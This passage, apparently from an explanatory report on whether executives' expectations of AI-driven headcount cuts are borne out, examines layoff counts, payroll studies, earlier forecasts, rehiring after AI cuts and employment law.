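The figure for October 2025 comes from Paoli (2025) in Fortune, and February's share comes from the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) confirms the much-quoted figure for May, the highest monthly count for AI since tracking began. The latest AI count, 142,393 for January to November, comes from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Subtracting earlier running totals from later ones gives most of the missing figures.

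AI-attributed cuts fell by about 97% between May and October and then rose sixteenfold in a month. AI's ability to do people's work can't have fallen and risen that sharply. The count depends on a few large announcements, so one company can change it substantially, as happened in November.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's release for that month, lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the most of any industry, and 15,790 in Ohio, the most of any state and up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Its plan probably accounts for most of both figures. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, it could also account for up to three-quarters of the 20,992.

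If Procter & Gamble spread its cuts evenly until the end of 2030, only about a quarter would fall within Mercer's two years, but the count for November 2026 would include them all.

Until the autumn, most of the AI-attributed cuts came from technology companies. These companies announced 149,023 cuts for all reasons in the first seven months of 2026, 31% of the total, and Challenger described AI-related cutting outside the technology sector as limited. In healthcare, the firm had recorded only one AI-attributed announcement since 2023, for 39 cuts at a Californian telehealth provider.

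AI-related layoffs may have begun spreading to more industries in November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) names the insurer Allstate as the other main example besides P&G. But two large companies in one month are weak evidence of a trend.

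### More cuts blamed on AI, fewer cuts overall

AI-attributed cuts were 160% higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, mostly because the federal government's mass dismissals of 2025 were not repeated in 2026. Excluding government cuts, the total still fell by about 23%.

If December 2026 resembles December 2025, employers will have announced about 728,000 job cuts in 2026. The yearly average from 1989 to 2025 was 752,194, and the United States had far fewer workers for much of that time. So far, AI has become a more common reason for job cuts in a year with relatively few of them.

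Fortune ran a headline saying that AI layoffs would be nine times higher in 2026. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, and the 2026 count had reached 2.6 times that by the end of November. To reach nine times, employers would have to announce about 350,000 more AI cuts in December.

That doesn't prove the finance chiefs behind the headline wrong, because they forecast a fall of 502,000 in total employment, most of it probably through reduced hiring. The 142,393 announced cuts are close to the roughly 167,000 extra departures that their forecast might include, but this may be a coincidence, because some of the announced cuts won't happen until after 2026 and the finance chiefs' total subtracts the jobs that AI adds.

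### Compared with ordinary layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in a typical month of 2025. In 2026, employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 announced cuts a month, or 0.8% of that number. In May, the peak month, the share was 2.3%.

The official count covers actual dismissals at employers of every size, while Challenger counts announced cuts, mostly from organisations large enough for their plans to become public. A restaurant that lets two waiters go appears only in the official figures. The comparison therefore can't show AI's share of layoffs, but it does show that cuts on this scale are too few to change the national total much.

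New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 a week in late 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. A wave of layoffs large enough to hurt the whole job market would normally push claims up within weeks. A hiring freeze would not, because people who never got a job usually can't claim benefits.

The monthly employment reports are more mixed. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). That category includes law, accounting, consulting and computer services, where AI can already do much of the work. It also includes cleaners and temporary staff. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).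 Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4%.

Neither month's figure is strong evidence on its own, because the sampling error in the monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs either way and the government revises its first estimates. Even if the finance chiefs were exactly right, AI's effect would be hard to detect in these totals, since a loss of 502,000 jobs over a year is about 42,000 a month, less than the sampling error.

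### Whether AI is the real reason

Critics accuse some companies of *AI washing*, which means blaming AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to talk about AI because it makes the cuts sound like progress. Andy Challenger believes companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively because doing so can win over investors, though it can also drive away employees and job applicants.

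Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that the business was strong and that a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. But Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later, so even after the cuts it would be much larger than before the pandemic.

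That history is consistent with over-hiring, but AI could also have contributed to the layoffs. An overstaffed company might have cut 1,000 jobs without AI and 4,000 with it. Only Block's managers might know how many they would have cut without AI.

One practical test of whether AI is behind job cuts is whether the employer can name the work that AI has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes this advice to Challenger and to Lightcast, a company that analyses labour market data. By this standard, Procter & Gamble's plan is more credible than a general appeal to efficiency, because it specifies a part of the company and a method, automation. But factories have been automating for generations, and robots that pack boxes may have little to do with the AI that Mercer's executives had in mind.

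Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. They are spending heavily on AI, and some of that money comes from the wage bill. In comments that CME Group reported with the April figures, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs, "the money for those roles is." Suppose a software company dismisses 100 people in marketing to pay for computing power. An executive who had predicted "at least some headcount reduction" because of AI would have been right, though a critic might call this AI washing because nobody has automated the marketing work.

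The count also misses some cuts. In 2025 Challenger classed 20,219 job cuts as "possibly AI" because the employer blamed new technology and alluded to AI without tying the cuts to it. Including them would raise that year's AI total by 37%, to 75,055. Other employers give a broad reason such as restructuring, which could include AI, or no reason at all. Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as governments start to regulate the subject, which would make the count less informative.

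In the first seven months of 2026, employers attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI, 57,476 to restructuring and 34,702 to cost-cutting. If AI were the hidden cause of every cut in the last two groups, it would account for 204,891 cuts, or 43% of the total. That is a rough upper limit and surely far too high as an estimate, since companies restructured and cut costs long before AI. In October 2025, cost-cutting was the leading reason for job cuts, with 50,437, and AI was second, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

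The larger omission from Challenger's figures is hiring that never happens, since a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. AI washing is a more serious problem than this omission for estimating how many people AI has put out of work, but the omission matters more for checking Mercer's 99%, because headcount also falls when companies don't replace people who leave.

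### Young workers in exposed jobs

If companies are quietly hiring less, young people should be among the first to notice because they are looking for their first jobs. Many CEOs also told Oliver Wyman that they planned to shift away from junior roles. Payroll records are a better source here than layoff announcements because they show how many people employers pay.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while care work is much less so. They compared employment in these groups by age, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

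Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with the least exposed. The relative decline was 13% in the first version of a study, from August 2025, and 16% in an update that November. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with their own work.

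The 16% decline is relative to the least exposed group, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the least exposed group grew from 100 to 110, for example, employment in the most exposed group would have fallen from 100 to about 92, which is 16% below 110. That fall could also come entirely from reduced hiring, because workers turn 26 and leave the age group every year, and the group shrinks if employers don't hire enough younger people to replace them.

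Many other things changed after 2022 that could also explain the decline. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies stopped hiring after expanding too fast in the pandemic. The Stanford team partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm. If a bank cuts back because of interest rates, that should affect its junior programmers and junior cashiers alike, so the comparison removes that effect. The decline also remained when the team left out technology firms. But a firm might respond to high interest rates by postponing software projects in particular, and comparing workers within the firm wouldn't remove that effect.

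The New York Fed tracks recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.8% in early 2025, well above the rate for all workers, and about the same at the end of the year. By then, more than 42% of those with jobs were in work that doesn't usually require a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment had already risen above the overall rate before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the problem, although it may have made it worse.

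### Studies that found little effect

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It compared this with the years after computers and the internet spread through workplaces, and found no sign of widespread disruption. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

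For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving some time, but their recorded earnings and hours did not change significantly. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

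These results are compatible with the Stanford study. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If they make up 2% of all workers and their employment falls by 16%, total employment falls by about 0.3%, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it was less likely to detect effects on people looking for work.

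All three studies cover the time before the two years Mercer asked about, or at most the very start of that period, so they can't show whether the executives were right. The Danish records end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. The studies do show that young workers in jobs exposed to AI were already struggling when Mercer surveyed the executives, and that most other workers were not.

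### Call centres

Call centres are a likely place for early losses because chatbots can answer many routine questions. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

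The timing suggests that AI contributed, but customers have also been moving from phone calls to websites and apps for years. Employment has fallen only about 5.3% from its peak in nearly three years. Call centres usually lose a far larger share of their staff to resignations each year, so they could have shrunk this much without dismissing anyone.

When jobs decline, even workers who find other work can end up worse off. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who left call centres for another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

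### How many firms are cutting

The job totals above can neither confirm nor refute Mercer's 99%, because they don't show how many firms reduced headcount. If the average AI-attributed announcement in 2026 involved 500 jobs, the 142,393 cuts would come from about 285 announcements. The United States has about 20,000 firms with at least 500 employees, so only a little over 1% of them would have announced AI cuts. But if each of the 20,000 had left five posts unfilled because of AI, all of them would have reduced headcount, and Challenger's count would not include the 100,000 unfilled jobs.

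Surveys that ask firms what has already happened come closer to testing the expectation. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment by the winter of 2025–26. In a 2026 survey by the financial data company S&P Global, AI-related job losses over the previous 12 months outweighed gains by 5 percentage points.

A figure like S&P Global's is normally the share of firms reporting job losses minus the share reporting gains, not a 5% fall in employment. If 80% of firms reported no effect, 12.5% would have reported losses and 7.5% gains. If each firm could give only one answer, at most 52.5% reported losses, and that would require every other firm to have reported gains. The true share is probably much lower.

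By 2026, far fewer than 99% of firms had reported a net loss of jobs to AI. This would contradict the executives Mercer surveyed only if they had expected a net loss at their own companies by then.

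## Whether executives will make the cuts they expect

Executives who expect AI to reduce headcount have tended to expect it too soon. In the summer of 2025, 32% of people surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey expected a reduction within a year. When McKinsey asked again in 2026, only 14% reported one. The expectation in Mercer's survey is easier to meet, since leaving a few posts unfilled would count as a reduction, and AI has improved a great deal since the executives answered. Most of them could well see some reduction by autumn 2027, but large cuts at nearly every company look unlikely by then.

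### Reasons to take the expectation seriously

Unlike an economist who predicts job cuts, a chief executive can order them. A finance chief can refuse to pay for a new post, and a head of HR can close a vacancy. Some of the 825 executives have much less say, but as a group they know their companies' budgets and help to set them.

Executives are also under pressure from boards and investors, who want tangible returns from AI spending, according to Mercer's *Why exponential performance is now a leadership survival test* (2026). Wages are one of the few large costs that managers can reduce within a year. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, believes that many CEOs turn to layoffs to show quick returns from AI, but considers this a mistake (Gartner, 2026). Mercer also reports that 77% of the investors it surveyed would be more likely to invest in companies committed to teaching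 employees about AI, though a survey answer doesn't commit them to doing so.

Companies may consider cuts even when they are growing. *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers* (Fore, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the German software company SAP was weighing at least 10,000 job cuts, 9% or more of its workforce, as part of a restructuring around AI. SAP's latest revenue was 13% higher than a year earlier, and its profits had grown about as fast. The company says it keeps its workforce under review and has made no decision on further measures.

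AI has improved faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April.

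Todd's review found that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. The executives Mercer surveyed may run carmakers or insurers, so the review is no evidence that they forecast well.

Forecasts of AI progress aren't enough to predict layoffs. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Over roughly the same period, AI progress beat most forecasts while AI-related job cuts fell short of them. Before a company can use a better model to cut jobs, it has to buy the model, connect it to its own systems, learn when to trust it and reorganise the work, and better AI speeds up only some of those steps.

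### How earlier forecasts turned out

McKinsey's comparison of expected and actual cuts is the most useful because some of the same people answered both times. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in 97 countries. Among those whose organisations used AI, 14% said AI had helped reduce total headcount over the past year, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The results were the same for the 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in the sample can't explain why the cuts fell short of expectations.

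The shortfall didn't make people more cautious. In 2026, 39% expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year. They may be overestimating the cuts again, or better AI may make the cuts possible this time.

CEOs also overestimated AI job cuts in late 2023. According to PwC's *Gen AI is a tool for growth, not just efficiency*, one in four of 4,702 CEOs planned to cut headcount by at least 5% in 2024 because of generative AI. When PwC (2025) surveyed 4,701 CEOs near the end of 2024, only 13% said generative AI had reduced their headcount, while 17% said it had increased it. The 13% includes cuts of less than 5%, so fewer than 13% made cuts as large as those planned.

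The same CEOs predicted AI's effect on profits more accurately than its effect on jobs. In slides on the survey, PwC (2025) reports that 46% had expected generative AI to raise profitability and 34% said it had.

The New York Fed asks firms in its region about AI every August. In 2025, 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, according to its *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). About the same share had expected this in 2024, but only 1% reported such layoffs in 2025. In 2026, 4% did, according to its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The forecasts covered August to February, but the reports a year later covered February to August, so layoffs in the autumn could have gone uncounted.

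| Who made the forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs surveyed by PwC | Late 2023 | 25% planned to cut headcount by at least 5% in 2024 because of generative AI | 13% reported a cut of any size |
| Service firms surveyed by the New York Fed | August 2024 | About 13% expected AI layoffs within six months | 1% reported them in August 2025 |
| Service firms surveyed by the New York Fed | August 2025 | 13% expected AI layoffs within six months | 4% reported them in August 2026 |
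| People surveyed by McKinsey | June–July 2025 | 32% expected AI to reduce headcount within a year | 14% reported a reduction |

Firms predicted reduced hiring more accurately than dismissals, but they still overestimated it. In 2025, nearly a quarter of the service firms that planned to use AI expected to hire fewer people because of it, and 15% of AI users reported doing so in 2026. Firms also overestimated retraining, which nearly half expected to do and just over a third did. They seem to overestimate how quickly they will change in general, not only how many people they will dismiss.

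Longer-term forecasts are harder to check. Employment figures count people, not roles, so they can't show whether the executives Mercer surveyed in 2018 were right about how many roles would disappear.

The share of Mercer's executives who see a reduction will probably be higher than the 43% we get by applying McKinsey's ratio to Mercer's 99%. McKinsey's respondents were looking one year ahead, and the smallest reduction they could choose was 3%, so someone whose company had lost 1% of its staff to AI would probably have answered "little or no change". Mercer's executives were looking two years ahead, and any reduction counts.

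Large companies that already use AI or automation report far more reductions. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, all of which were at least piloting AI agents, automation or similar tools. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Gartner doesn't give the size of the reductions or say that the tools caused all of them. The result makes Mercer's 99% seem more plausible, at least for large companies and small cuts.

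### Small returns so far

A company has less reason to cut staff if AI saves it little. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its effect as significant. PwC (2026) reported in January that 56% of CEOs had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both. Kreacic and colleagues found that 53% of CEOs considered it too early to assess the return, up from 41% a year before.

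Yet 80% of the people McKinsey surveyed said AI had made them more productive. Both results can be true, because saving time doesn't automatically save money. If ten accountants each save four hours of a 40-hour week, their firm gains the equivalent of one accountant but still pays ten salaries. To profit from the time, it must give them more work, or wait until one resigns and divide that person's work among the other nine.

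Marsh reports that 63% of the executives in Mercer's survey name redesigning work for AI and automation as the people initiative with the greatest return, but only 32% believe their workforce can optimally combine human and machine capabilities. So at least 31% favour redesign but lack that confidence. This is a reason to expect the cuts to be delayed, since a company whose people can't yet work well with AI will struggle to do the same work with fewer of them. Only 46% of HR leaders, who would have to carry out much of the redesign, expect it to bring the greatest return.

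The 32% is weaker evidence against job cuts than it looks, because a company can leave posts unfilled without combining people and machines "optimally". An executive who doubts that staff can work with AI might even replace more of them. Poor returns can also lead to cuts if managers need the savings to pay for AI or satisfy investors.

### Rehiring after AI cuts

Some companies have cut jobs because of AI and then found that they still needed people. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The staff union objected that the number of calls was rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision.

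Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. But it had shrunk from about 5,500 employees to about 3,400 in two years, mostly by not replacing employees who left, and the new hires didn't return it to its old size.

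Surveys suggest that reversals are fairly common among companies that cut jobs for AI. The highest figures, reported in HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, come from a February 2026 poll of 600 HR professionals by Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 33% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles, and another 36% for more than half. If these organisations each cut the same number of jobs, they had refilled at least 26% of the total.

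Other estimates are lower. The recruitment firm Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, found that roughly 29% to 32% of companies that cut roles because of AI had reopened and refilled them, according to Forkast. An August 2026 TechSpot overview also cites some studies that found about a third, but this includes companies that regretted the cuts without rehiring anyone.

Visier, a company that analyses workforce data, examined 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. About 5.3% of laid-off workers later returned to the same employer, according to TechSpot, and the rate had recently begun to rise. This figure covers layoffs for any reason, and it doesn't contradict the higher ones. For example, if a company lays off 100 people and later refills 40 of the posts, five of them with former staff, it has reversed 40% of its cuts but rehired only 5% of the people.

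Few companies have laid people off because of AI, so reversals can't affect many companies. Of the service firms using AI, 4% reported AI layoffs to the New York Fed. If two-thirds of those had rehired, that would be under 3% of service firms using AI. Rehiring also doesn't necessarily mean Mercer's executives are wrong, since the company that refilled 40 of the 100 posts it cut still employs 60 fewer people.

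Two widely quoted figures on this subject are predictions, not counts of what companies have done. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon the plan. The following February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027 for similar work under different job titles. The second prediction will be hard to check because a company can present a reversal as a new role by changing the job title.

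### Testing Mercer's advice

Mercer argues that returns come from redesigning work and retraining people, not from replacing staff with technology. Its chief executive, Pat Tomlinson, complained in January 2026 that many organisations were "merely substituting old approaches with technology". Fore reports that in an SAP survey, 72% of senior leaders said most organisations that claim to transform work with AI are only automating existing jobs faster. Mercer sells advice on redesigning work, so evidence from other sources is a better test of its argument.

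Gartner's survey of large companies gives Mercer some support. Workforce reductions were almost equally common among companies with higher returns from the technology and those with modest or negative returns, so cutting staff doesn't seem to explain the higher returns. But about 80% of companies have made reductions, so knowing only whether a company cut staff doesn't distinguish it well from the others. Deep cuts might have had better or worse results than small ones. Poitevin says companies improve their returns by investing more in skills and roles, but Gartner's announcement gives no figure for this.

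McKinsey offers better evidence for redesign. Nearly three-quarters of its "high performers", the 6% who reported large gains from AI, said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But there were only 92 high performers, and the gains could have led to the redesign, since a company already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

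Redesign and job cuts can also go together. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments in September and October 2025, the same two months in which Mercer questioned its executives. It found that:

- 85% were adding tasks to the jobs of frontline staff
- 75% were moving staff into entirely new roles within the department
- 63% were reducing frontline headcount gradually through attrition
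- 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027

The 63% probably includes many leaders who had only begun or planned to shrink their teams. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* (2026) reports that only a fifth of the 321 service leaders Gartner surveyed that October had already reduced staff because of AI. Even so, about twice as many chose attrition as layoffs, and many must have been redesigning jobs while shrinking their teams. A company could follow Mercer's advice closely and still reduce headcount, as the 99% expect.

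The evidence for retraining is thinner. A fair test would compare companies that retrained their staff with similar companies that dismissed theirs, and none of these surveys does that. Executives may not be investing enough to make such a test possible soon, since only half of those in Mercer's survey agreed that they were spending enough to close the skills gap they expected.

### Laws, shortages and growing demand

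Employment law can delay layoffs or make them expensive, but the rules vary widely among the places where Mercer surveyed executives. In the United States, federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but these employers rarely have to justify the layoffs. British employers that plan 20 or more redundancies at one site must start consulting staff at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if they plan 100 or more. In Germany, a company whose employees have elected a works council must consult it before every dismissal. French law accepts technological change as a reason for dismissal, but the employer must first try to find the person another job.

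In China, some employers have lost cases over replacing workers with AI. In December 2025, the Beijing authorities publicised the case of a map data collector who was dismissed after the employer automated the task with AI. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not a change of that kind. In spring 2026, news outlets reported that a court in Hangzhou had also sided with an employee, who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over the work.

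Under these rulings, companies can still give people's work to AI, but it is risky to dismiss someone for that reason alone without offering a reasonable alternative. Companies in China, France and Germany can still shrink through attrition, so strict laws may slow a reduction without preventing it.

A shortage of workers can keep AI from reducing headcount. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 posts but can fill only 950 of them. If AI takes over the work of 50 people, the hospital can cut the 50 vacant posts and still employ 950 people. More than half of the executives Mercer surveyed named talent scarcity as a top influence on their plans, so many may use AI first to cover for people they can't find. Shortages also slow the adoption of AI. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, roughly a third of the firms that didn't use AI said they lacked staff with the technical skills to use it effectively.

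The cost of AI can also slow job cuts. About one in five people McKinsey surveyed said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of running costs, which makes it harder to replace employees with software.

Growing demand can cancel out the reduction. Suppose 100 people answer 1,000 calls a day, and AI starts handling 30% of them. The company now needs only 70 people, but if new customers raise the number of calls to about 1,430 a day, it needs all 100 again. Something similar may have happened in customer service, where Gartner found that staff numbers had held steady while the staff supported more customers, according to National Technology News. An executive at the example company could still say that AI had reduced headcount, because without it the company would have needed 143 people.
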